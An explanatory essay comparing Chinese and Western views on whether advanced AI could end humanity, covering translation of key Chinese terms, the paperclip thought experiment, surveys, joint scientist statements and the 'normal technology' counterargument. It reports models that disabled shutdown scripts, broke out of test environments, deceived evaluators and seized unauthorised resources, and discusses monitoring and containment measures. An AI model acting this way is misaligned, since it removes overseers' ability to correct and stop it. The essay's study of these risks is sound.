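# Chinese and Western Attitudes to the Idea That AI Could End Humanity

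## What is being compared, and the ideas needed to follow it

Some AI researchers, company leaders and campaigners believe that very capable AI could kill everyone, or leave humanity permanently unable to control its own future. People in China and the West (mostly the United States, Britain and Europe) react differently to that belief. The size of the difference depends on which people are compared and exactly what they were asked.

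In the 47-country survey behind the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 69 percent of Chinese respondents judged that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. This fits the common impression that Westerners worry about AI and Chinese people don't. Yet the committee that drafts China's official AI safety framework has warned that a future AI might end up "competing with humanity for control", a passage that the legal scholar Li Qiang quotes in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). The public's enthusiasm doesn't contradict the committee's worry, because they are different people and were thinking about different things.

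### The basic terms

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) similarly describes an existential catastrophe as one that "permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential", with extinction as the clearest case. The loss must be permanent, so a war that killed a billion people would be horrific but not an existential catastrophe in this sense if the survivors rebuilt.

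When people in either country say "existential risk", they may or may not mean human extinction. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), written by American experts for an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI and national security, defines an event as existential if it permanently harms at least 20 percent of the world's population, or if it makes half of global infrastructure or livable environment unusable, even temporarily. In China, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, has praised the 2025 edition of the official framework for bringing "existential risks" into policy. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that his examples were AI evolving uncontrollable behaviour and people using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction.

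An existential risk narrative is any argument, forecast or story in which advanced AI causes such an outcome.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time. The definition of AGI is vague enough that people disagree about whether existing systems meet it. HKU's *artificial general intelligence (AGI) 通用人工智慧*, a glossary entry for interpreters, includes a February 2026 news report on philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists who argued in the journal Nature that AGI already exists.

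A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers and users did not want. It differs from an AI that breaks down, since it may be very good at what it does. Misalignment also differs from misuse, in which an AI follows a user's harmful instructions, for example by helping a terrorist with a pathogen.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment is one possible cause, and the American experts at Brookings also name deception, self-improvement and self-replication. If engineers can still switch off a misaligned model and retrain it, they have not lost control of it. Loss of control also varies in degree. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, sorts cases into "deviation", "bounded" loss of control and "strict" loss of control.

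The worry about extinction usually involves four steps: someone builds AGI or something more capable, it turns out to be misaligned, people lose control of it, and they never regain control. Many people accept the first step but reject the second, or accept the first three but reject the fourth.

### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known illustration of that chain is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 essay "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence".

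1. Somebody gives an AI a harmless goal: make as many paperclips as possible. While the AI is weak, this works nicely. It orders wire, adjusts the machines and cuts waste.
2. The AI becomes far more capable than any human. It can now invent technology, earn money, and out-plan and out-argue the people around it. Its goal has not changed.
3. Certain things help with almost any goal, and they help with this one. More metal, energy, factories and computers mean more paperclips. Staying switched on means more paperclips too, because an AI that somebody has turned off makes none. The same goes for keeping its goal intact: if people rewrite the goal, the future holds fewer paperclips. So the AI gathers resources and resists both shutdown and correction, with no fear of death or lust for power involved.
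4. Humans live on land, and out of materials, that the AI can turn into paperclips or paperclip factories. They might also try to interfere. The AI converts the Earth, then begins on space, and humanity dies as a side effect.

Bostrom used the paperclip example to show that an AI can be highly intelligent without having decent goals. An AI clever enough to take over the world could still pursue paperclips, because that goal is stupid only by human values, which the AI was never given. The example also shows how a catastrophe could happen without malice from any human or machine.

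The paperclip story is a thought experiment rather than a forecast, and it contains no evidence about how likely any of its steps are. It depends on two assumptions, that an AI pursues one goal without limit and that people fail to notice or intervene in time. Critics dispute both. They point out, for instance, that engineers do not build today's language models to maximise a single quantity, and that these models plainly understand that a request for paperclips is not a request to destroy the biosphere. Defenders answer that a model can understand what people want without being motivated to do it, and that training might produce such a model, though a thought experiment can't settle whether it would.

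Some AI models have behaved in ways that resemble the third step on a small scale. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the newest edition of the official Chinese framework from the cybersecurity standards committee TC260, warns that a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation to finish a task, and may deceive its evaluators or refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to get a better score. These models acquired resources or avoided shutdown as a means to an ordinary end, but the cases provide no direct evidence about step four.

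### Chinese words that do not line up with English ones

Much of the evidence on Chinese attitudes is in Chinese, and four terms cause most of the trouble.

The first is 安全 (*anquan*), which means both "safety" and "security". In English, safety is mostly about harm a system might cause, while security suggests an enemy. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* points out that English is unusual in having two words. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) criticises researchers for sometimes using them interchangeably. But the Chinese word covers more. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), it ranges from extreme risks and the cybersecurity of models to "content security", meaning control over politically sensitive output.

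TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) defines AI safety risks broadly. It lists biased algorithms, stolen models, foreign export restrictions that cut off the supply of chips, "cognitive warfare" and, last, AI trying to seize control from humans. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, similarly grouped national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity when describing what the 2025 edition protects (China Daily, 2025).

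This has led to a dispute over how to read Chinese statements. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, has written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is a reply to such optimism. It cites standards, in force since November 2025, that require developers to guard against 31 "main safety and security risks". Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, top the list. Developers must keep at least 2,000 test questions to check for such risks. When a company working under those rules promises AI 安全, the promise may be largely about censorship.

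That is a good reason not to count every Chinese mention of "AI safety" as a mention of extinction. Some should still count, since the warning about AI seizing control appears in the same family of documents, in words that are hard to read any other way. The only safe way to tell is to look at which risk the speaker goes on to describe.

失控 (*shikong*), loss of control, is the usual official term for the most extreme AI risk. It is also loose, though it sounds more specific. In the glossary from Tsinghua CISS (a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing), Li Qiang found no established Chinese definition of the term for AI. Li proposed that it means either that the system fails to work towards the objectives humans intended, or that humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. Read literally, the first condition includes an ordinary malfunction. Li also applies the term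 to the danger that terrorists will learn from AI how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, in which case humans have lost control of knowledge rather than of the AI itself.

So a translator's small choices matter. In a 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that has long warned of human extinction, interprets this as a warning that AI could escape human control. This is a fair reading because Xi was talking about AI "advancing at a staggering speed", but the phrase "loss of control" alone would not establish it.

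The standard Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), literally means "general artificial intelligence", so "general" describes the AI as a whole rather than the intelligence. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, examined hundreds of Chinese documents and concluded that the term refers to more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of human level, reach it or pass it. Others think this distinction is overstated. According to CSET's *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*, the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept that Ben Goertzel was popularising in English as AGI. Goertzel later said he preferred Wang's word order but kept "AGI" because "GAI" might be misconstrued.

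The disagreement over what 通用人工智能 means matters because it affects how policy is read. China's 2026 five-year plan mentions exploring development paths for 通用人工智能. Commenters on *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, an online forum post, split over whether this commits Beijing to building what Silicon Valley means by AGI or only software that is useful for many jobs. Specialists are split in the same way. Kyle Chan, in the newsletter High Capacity, takes the few official texts that use the term to mean something like "general-purpose AI". The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues for the opposite view. The wording alone can't settle the question because the term covers both meanings, and a scientist describing a human-like artificial mind may use it quite differently from an official planning for industry.

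The Chinese term 强人工智能 (*qiang rengong zhineng*) literally means "strong AI". In English, the philosopher John Searle used that phrase in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. Chinese surveys use it as a single label for AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence. A respondent who says that strong AI threatens humanity might be picturing a program that does office work without tiring, a conscious robot, or something far more capable than any human. The percentage who give that answer therefore can't be compared directly with a Western percentage for AGI.

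### Whose attitude, and towards what

Claims about what "China thinks" or "the West thinks" combine the views of at least five groups: the public, researchers, companies, the media and the government. Each group's views are known from different kinds of evidence, which can mislead in different ways. Pollsters can ask the public directly, but the answers depend on the wording. Researchers also answer surveys, sign statements and give talks. Companies' statements may be meant to sell products or impress investors. Media coverage reflects what editors want and, in China, what censors allow. Governments publish plans and warnings that may be aimed at foreigners, their own officials or both.

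Attitudes to AI can differ widely between groups in China. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) reports that consumers there mostly like AI and that the government wants it to penetrate 90 percent of society by 2030, though Xi has also warned that it must not "spiral out of control". It also reports that censors delete posts about crashes involving autonomous driving, so the lack of alarm on the Chinese internet is weak evidence that the public is unworried. Some Chinese scientists discuss the dangers of AI in speeches given in Chinese to domestic audiences. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* collects such speeches and argues that they are among the most authoritative views a Chinese layperson following AI will have come across.

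The groups also overlap. Sheehan and Singer note that the acknowledgements of the government-guided framework of 2025 include Alibaba, Huawei, universities and research laboratories. A company may also have no single view. According to Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Chinese firms often lack a shared internal definition of AGI, and their leaders' public statements about it are frequently personal opinion.

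Three attitudes are often confused, even within a single group or person: optimism about AI products, the belief that AGI is coming, and the belief that AGI could end humanity. None of them implies either of the others.

Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is trying to build AGI, but says that most people at companies who talk about AGI are using the term to raise money. Zhu is confident in the goal and contemptuous of much of the excitement about it, but these views don't show what Zhu thinks about extinction. The leaders of several Western AI companies sell AI products enthusiastically, expect AGI soon and have said that it might kill everyone. A Hollywood screenwriter may hate AI for threatening the profession but still regard talk of extinction as science fiction.

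The 69 and 35 percent figures measure the first attitude. They come from a benefit–harm question, which asked how the benefits of AI compare with the risks "for you personally", with a specific application in mind. An extinction question asks instead whether AI could end or threaten the human species, and someone who is delighted with a medical chatbot can answer yes to it without contradiction.

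The second and third attitudes are easier to confuse, because a person's overall estimate of the danger is roughly the product of the two, the chance that AGI arrives and the chance that it proves fatal if it does. Suppose two people both put the danger at 5 percent. One is certain that AGI is coming but sees only a 5 percent chance that it will be fatal. The other thinks AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of being fatal. A pollster who recorded only their overall estimates would count them as agreeing. But if both were convinced that AGI was certain to arrive, the first person's estimate would stay at 5 percent and the second's would rise to 50 percent.

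## The view that advanced AI could end humanity, and who holds it in each country

The argument that AI could cause human extinction has three premises: AI will exceed human ability, nobody can yet reliably set or check its goals, and gaining resources and avoiding shutdown help achieve most goals. If these are true, humans might permanently lose control of AI. Western writers produced the best-known versions of this argument. Several of China's most senior computer scientists make much the same argument, though they disagree with their Western colleagues and with each other about some of the reasons and about what to do.

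### The argument, premise by premise

According to Logogram, Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, saw no fundamental barrier in 2015 to building a machine that matches the human brain. He thought such a machine could then surpass humans because it could run without rest, cooperate on any scale and keep improving itself. He has kept his forecast for AGI at around 2045.

Others expect it sooner, and progress has been fast. In April 2026 a group of Chinese and Western scientists meeting in London wrote that frontier models finish in hours coding work that would take expert teams weeks. They added that in two years the models had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them at designing and troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes their full statement.

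The second premise follows from how developers make these models. They train a model by rewarding the outputs they like and keeping whatever internal machinery produces them, rather than writing its goals into its code. A model that shares its developers' goals will score well, but so will a model with other goals that has learned what its developers like to see. Nobody can yet reliably tell the two apart by examining their internal workings.

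Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua University professor and the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, says that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design (Jin, 2025, *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). A mathematician can prove that a sorting program will always sort, but has no comparable proof about what a language model will do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that AI systems might develop "an ability to deceive humans and an inclination to seek power" on their own (quoted in Taipei Times, 2025).

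The paperclip maximiser illustrates the third premise, which also applies to more ordinary jobs. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate at the University of Toronto and probably the most famous scientist to hold this view, explained the premise to an audience in Shanghai in July 2025. According to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, he said that AI agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people assign them, and that they will seek more control to achieve those goals.

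Hinton argued that switching such agents off might not work because they could easily manipulate people. This introduces the fourth premise. The loss would be permanent for a similar reason, since an AI with both the motive and the ability to resist correction would continue to have them. Engineers can learn from plane crashes because they are still in charge afterwards, but people might not be in charge after a failure of this kind.

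People who accept the argument disagree widely about the odds. The American theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treat extinction as the default result of building superintelligence. Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI contributes to human extinction within three decades, according to *Anthropic discovers that if, someone builds ASI, we all die* in the Macau Daily Times. Someone can think each of the four premises more likely than not and still reach a low estimate. If each has a 60 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the overall chance is about 13 percent.

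### The premise that critics most often reject

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, asked 111 AI researchers and engineers whether they agreed with nine statements. The most common objection to a specific premise of the argument for existential risk was that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, which 42 percent agreed with. Thirty-seven percent expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own, and 35 percent thought that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. The ranking is rough because these figures are close together and only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied.

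To the point that the danger is distant, people who hold this view reply that it can still be urgent, because the remedy may also take decades. They also say that the danger no longer looks distant. Field published in January 2025, when just 27 percent of the respondents thought that existing methods could produce AGI, and most of the coding and laboratory results that the London scientists cite are newer than that.

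A critic can accept the timing and still insist that a very capable AI would remain a tool. In Field's data, people who believed this also tended to believe that an AI could be switched off and that catastrophic risks are overstated, so this disagreement seems more basic than the one about timing. Hinton gives the usual reply, that a tool which pursues a task over weeks already has a goal and will therefore have subgoals.

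People who hold this view also cite experiments. Nolan (2025), in *AI godfather Yoshua Bengio says current AI models are showing dangerous behaviors*, reports that Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, was setting up a non-profit to build "honest" AI because current models deceive, cheat and lie. This evidence supports the second and third premises much more than the fourth, because a critic can accept that models deceive people in tests and still expect people to keep catching them.

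Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. About 63 percent of respondents didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the third premise, or had only heard of it. Those who knew it better were less likely to trust the off switch. But the correlation was modest (−0.30), and the causation could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read the arguments for worrying.

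### Chinese scientists who hold the view

On 18 July 2023 the UN Security Council invited Jack Clark of Anthropic and Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, to brief it on AI, according to its official record, *Maintenance of international peace and security*. Zeng told the Council there was a risk "of AI replacing and causing the extinction of humankind" in both the short term and the long term.

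*AI for the good of international peace and security* (Zeng, 2023), the text of a briefing, gives different reasons why AI could end humanity in the short term and in the long term. In the short term, Zeng argues, the danger is that current systems are information-processing tools that only seem intelligent and don't understand life or death, while people have no protection against the way AI exploits human weakness. He wants humans to control every AI-enabled weapon and to make the final decision on nuclear weapons. In the long term, the danger is that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and Zeng says finding such reasons might take decades. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, published the speech the day after he gave it.

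Zeng went further in an interview with Peng Fei, a commentator at the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper. In the excerpts in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he argues that a superintelligence's capabilities could amplify even a minor mismatch between its goals and human values into a catastrophe. He also expects reinforcement learning from human feedback, today's main method of instilling values, to fail. This method trains a model towards the answers that people rate most highly. Zeng doesn't explain why it would fail, but the standard explanation is that people can't rate work they no longer understand.

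He concluded that it is better to slow down and lay a foundation for safety than to risk something irreversible. China Daily added that the views don't necessarily represent its own. So the interview is good evidence that Chinese state media will print this view, but weak evidence that officials share it.

In June 2025, Andrew Yao warned that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people," and he called for attention to "existential risks" from AI. MIRI quotes both remarks from the *South China Morning Post*. A month later Yao was milder, and he evidently thought the problem could be solved. According to Jin, he said that AGI was arriving faster than anticipated and that several experts thought humans would struggle to control an AI smarter than themselves, but also that people everywhere could enjoy a better life if governments handled safety well.

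Some others have signed stronger warnings than they have given in speeches. MIRI lists Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua and an adviser to China's State Council, among those who have expressed concern about the deadly potential of superhuman AI, but it quotes Xue saying only that international agreements on AI are "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". Xue said this in April 2026 on a panel that the American senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill. China-US Focus reports that Xue and Zeng joined by video, alongside the American-based researchers Max Tegmark and David Krueger. Zeng told the panel that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk.

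Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua, compared AI to nuclear technology in 2023 and wondered whether humanity would have been better off never discovering uranium and radium. Zhang has also signed texts that mention extinction, which this remark did not.

Zhang Bo, an older scientist who helped found AI research in China in the 1970s, is not among the few scientists Western audiences usually hear from. He has said that "if the intelligence of machines surpasses ours, we will lose control over them". Logogram notes that Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security, and so has some incentive to emphasise the danger. He also uses "lose control" loosely. In 2022 he said that people had already lost control of AI while it was still rudimentary, by which he meant that neural networks are hard to govern.

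Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. That July he warned that an AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, Zheng had not previously spoken in public about the safety of frontier AI.

### The joint statements

Chinese and Western scientists have also signed the same documents. The table counts signatories by where they work, because many have lived in both China and the West. For instance, Yao moved to the United States in 1967 and spent most of his career there before returning to China in 2004.

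| Date | Text | Main claim or demand | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | Include Huang Tiejun and Zeng Yi |
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Several hundred, at least 7 at Chinese institutions |
| October 2023 | Oxford dialogue | Uncontrolled frontier AI could pose unacceptable risks to humanity | 4 Chinese, 15 other |
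| March 2024 | Beijing dialogue | Ban AI that can replicate or improve itself, seek power or deceive its creators | 13 Chinese, 11 other |
| September 2024 | Venice dialogue | AI safety is a global public good, and states need emergency agreements | 11 Chinese, 20 other |
| July 2025 | Shanghai dialogue | Some current systems already undermine their makers' control | 15 Chinese, 17 other |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Tens of thousands, including Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin |
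| April 2026 | London dialogue | States should jointly prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Include Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin |

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised the pause letter in spring 2023, but the leading labs did not pause. In mid-2025, Huang claimed that OpenAI had still not released GPT-5 because of the letter. Logogram finds this implausible, since OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime.

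The second text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, was a single sentence. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Zeng, Zhang Ya-Qin, another Tsinghua professor and a research director at the Chinese company SenseTime. The sentence gave no probability, date or cause, which made it easy to sign. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent could agree with it as readily as someone who put it at 90 percent.

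The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a better source on the beliefs the two groups share, because participants spend several days drafting each text. Yao, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, convened the first dialogue near Oxford. The table's counts for the first four dialogues come from the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Nearly everyone in the "other" group works in North America or Europe. The exceptions are one signatory from Singapore at the Beijing dialogue and two at the Venice dialogue.

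The group's wording has changed from meeting to meeting. The Oxford signatories asked governments to prevent "worst-case outcomes from malicious or careless actors", according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, but their headline claim did not mention extinction. Five months later, the group's Beijing statement referred to "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", as quoted by Silicon UK. Thirteen of its 24 signatories worked at Chinese institutions, which is evidence against the idea that only Westerners worry about this. The signatories then presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials.

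At Shanghai, the signatories began to describe the danger as a present one, writing that "some AI systems today already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine safety efforts. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation whose head also signed, interprets the change as a greater sense of urgency.

The London statement, by contrast, is mostly about terrorists, criminals and lone individuals using AI to make pathogens and to carry out cyberattacks, which the signatories expected to do significant damage within a year. They mention loss of control near the end, as one of the broader risks ahead. The meeting was about AI-enabled attacks, which were the more pressing problem and perhaps also the one governments were most likely to act on, so the statement's emphasis doesn't mean the group has stopped worrying about extinction.

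The *Statement on Superintelligence* goes furthest, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. The Future of Life Institute lists Yao among the signatories, and Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* also lists Zhang Ya-Qin. The statement's website showed 71,390 signatures in July 2026, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while another Future of Life Institute page shows 134,015. Both totals are nearly useless as measures of scientific opinion because the signatories include musicians, politicians and members of the public.

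### How the Chinese and Western arguments compare

Zeng's remark that superintelligence has no practical reason to protect humans differs slightly from the usual Western argument. Bostrom and Hinton argue that a very capable AI would want resources and continued operation, which would bring it into conflict with people, while Zeng considers what would stop it from harming them. Each argument is incomplete without the other, because indifference alone would not lead an AI to harm anyone, and an AI that wanted resources would be tolerable if it cared about people.

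In a 2024 interview quoted by MIRI, Zeng said that a superintelligence would see humans the way humans see ants, and that many people expect it to compete with humans for resources. Computer scientists at Peking University have written that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default be catastrophic. Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same about superintelligence.

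Some Chinese researchers link the danger to AI becoming conscious, whereas the paperclip maximiser, a Western thought experiment, needs only competence and a goal to be dangerous. Zeng told the *People's Daily* commentator that a superintelligence would develop autonomous consciousness, which he treated as part of the reason it would be hard to control. Zhang Bo has warned of catastrophe if AI develops "subjective consciousness", and a 2021 paper that Huang wrote with six colleagues lists "uncontrollability of consciousness" among the sources of risk.

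This difference may be partly one of vocabulary. Logogram thinks Zhang's term probably refers to long-term goals, awareness of one's situation and strategic planning, in which case the two sides mean nearly the same thing. But Zeng calls superintelligence a "life-like entity", which is harder to explain as a difference in wording. Anyone who believes that AI must be conscious to be dangerous has a reason to worry less about systems that seem to lack consciousness, and in the Western view that would be a serious mistake.

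Chinese and Western timescales overlap. Huang's date of 2045 falls within Hinton's three-decade timeframe, and both fit the Beijing statement's phrase "within our lifetimes". Yao has moved towards shorter timelines, as many Westerners have.

Zeng wants a superintelligence to develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism rather than merely obey rules imposed from outside. Hinton proposed something similar in August 2025, when he suggested giving AI "maternal instincts" so that it would care about people even after surpassing them, according to Zhang (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity Without "Maternal Instincts"*. Neither has shown how to do this, and if developers can't reliably set an AI's goals, as the second premise holds, they can't reliably make it altruistic either. According to the Zeng briefing, Zeng also suggests that humans may first have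 to change how they treat each other, other species and the environment.

There is at least as much disagreement within China as between China and the West. Huang signed the pause letter but later argued for building better defences rather than slowing progress. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate, which he calls the "45-degree law". Yao signed a call for prohibition. The views of the Western signatories of the 2023 extinction statement range just as widely, from campaigners who want to stop AI development to the chief executives of companies racing to build AGI.

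Chinese and Western research agendas are even more alike. In *Import AI 422* (July 2025), Clark reviewed a Chinese paper that tested models for dangers such as collusion between AI agents, and found "almost a 1:1 overlap" with the risks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google examine in their own models.

### How far the signatories represent their field

At the four dialogues from Oxford to Shanghai, 25 people from Chinese institutions provided 43 signatures. Yao signed all four statements. Several of the 25 are not AI scientists: Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister, Gao Qiqi is a professor of international relations, and Tian Suning is an investor. The organisers also choose whom to invite, and people who dismiss the subject presumably don't take part. This selection affects the Western signatories too, so polls of researchers are a better guide to how common the view is.

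The signatories have more influence than their number suggests. The Carnegie Endowment traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, and Yao, Xue and Zeng now help lead China's AI safety institute. Their views are therefore poor evidence of what the average researcher thinks, but fairly good evidence of what officials have heard.

Logogram considers it plausible that some Chinese experts talk about AI safety largely to be seen as part of a global class of farsighted visionaries, especially if their interest is recent and thin. Their institutions' work is one check on their sincerity. The Shanghai AI Laboratory under Zhou runs one of China's largest clusters of safety research, whereas the Beijing Academy of AI, which Huang chairs, has not been a major producer of it. Sincerity is also hard to judge because Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting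 Party guidelines in public. They have considerable room to speak on questions where the leadership has not settled its view, and extinction risk has so far been one of them, but an expert who thought that China's own programme ought to stop would have good reason to keep quiet.

Some Chinese scholars doubt that the shared warnings are significant. Dong Ting, a colleague of Yao, Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin at Tsinghua, argues in an essay from Tsinghua CISS that "defining AI risk has itself become a new arena for international competition". Dong writes that people can measure a nuclear weapon's blast and the indicators of climate change, but nobody can get everyone to agree on whether AI's greatest risk is unemployment, discrimination, a superintelligent takeover or something people haven't yet heard of.

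## The view that AI is a technology like any other

Many people reject the premise of the argument that AI could end humanity. They regard AI as a powerful tool, like electricity or the internet, which people will adopt over decades and regulate as they find out what goes wrong. The fullest statement of this view is an American paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Much of Chinese AI policy rests on similar assumptions.

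They call AI "normal", but they expect it to matter about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and they worry about mass surveillance, inequality and the decline of democracy. They think people and organisations will cause these harms by using AI for their own ends, whereas the extinction argument is about what the AI itself might do.

### Why intelligence is not enough

AI affects society in stages. Researchers improve a model, companies build products on it, people start using the products, and eventually organisations and laws change. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote in Seoul published in the pair's newsletter, Narayanan said that the last stage takes decades and had barely begun, even in software engineering. Factory owners who replaced their steam engines with electric ones gained little until some 40 years later, after they had rearranged the whole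 factory around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Slow adoption also gives people time to learn from accidents. Automated trading probably contributed to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which share prices briefly collapsed, and regulators responded by introducing curbs such as automatic trading halts. Steamboats, meatpacking and aviation all went through periods in which companies competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the cost. These machines were faster or stronger than people, but regulating them did not require a theory of the machines' goals.

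The other half of the argument is about power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as "the ability to modify one's environment". Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so an AI working alone should be compared with a person working with AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they disagree with people like Hinton about where to intervene. If a capable enough AI will gain power whatever anyone does, researchers must learn to give it good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead stop the AI from gaining power. They suggest giving each system only the permissions its task requires, making its actions reversible, having people and simpler AIs monitor it, and stopping it automatically when it crosses a limit. This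 is the best part of their case because none of these measures requires anyone to know the AI's goals.

They apply the same reasoning to the paperclip maximiser. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. A writer for the American technology publisher O'Reilly similarly says that anyone who notices an AI manufacturing paperclips should pull the plug.

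That argument covers an AI too literal-minded to pass its tests, but not one that knows what its testers want to see and behaves well until it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and note that defenders can examine a model's internals and use other AIs to catch it. Their position depends on detection keeping up with deception, and Bengio and Yao are much less confident that it will.

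Narayanan and Kapoor call the danger "speculative", but they don't claim to have shown that it is zero. They explain the term with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. Catastrophic misalignment may similarly turn out to be impossible for the kinds of AI that people actually build, and research could show this. A speculative risk can still be worth a lot of effort, as the astronomers evidently thought this one was.

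### The claim that doom narratives do harm

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the warnings are both wrong and dangerous. In a public exchange with Max Tegmark in October 2023, he argued that governments persuaded by the warnings would regulate openly available AI out of existence, leaving a few companies in control of the technology, which he considered the real catastrophe.

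Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same conflict more evenly. Keeping powerful AI in few hands might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate wealth and power. Spreading AI widely would avoid that concentration but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. So LeCun's argument is a good reason to consider the harm that acting on a warning could do, but it isn't evidence that the warning is false. If the chance of extinction were 20 percent, a monopoly might be worth accepting.

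Before ChatGPT existed, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. Evolution gave humans that desire, he said, but engineers have no reason to give it to machines. The usual reply is that control is useful for almost any goal, which was the third premise in the last section.

All these critics work in the West, where their view is not a fringe one. A September 2025 guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology lists three opinion pieces in the New York Times that discussed the original essay in depth within a month, as well as an article in the Economist. According to the guide, the essay's view could be regarded as sceptical only "in the Silicon Valley bubble".

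### What China's AI+ targets count

Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China's AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. That August the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI+" plan, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which covers science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Geopolitechs' *China releases AI Plus policy* compares the plan with the earlier "Internet Plus" policy, under which people ordered takeaways online but the food stayed the same. Officials expect AI to change the products as well.

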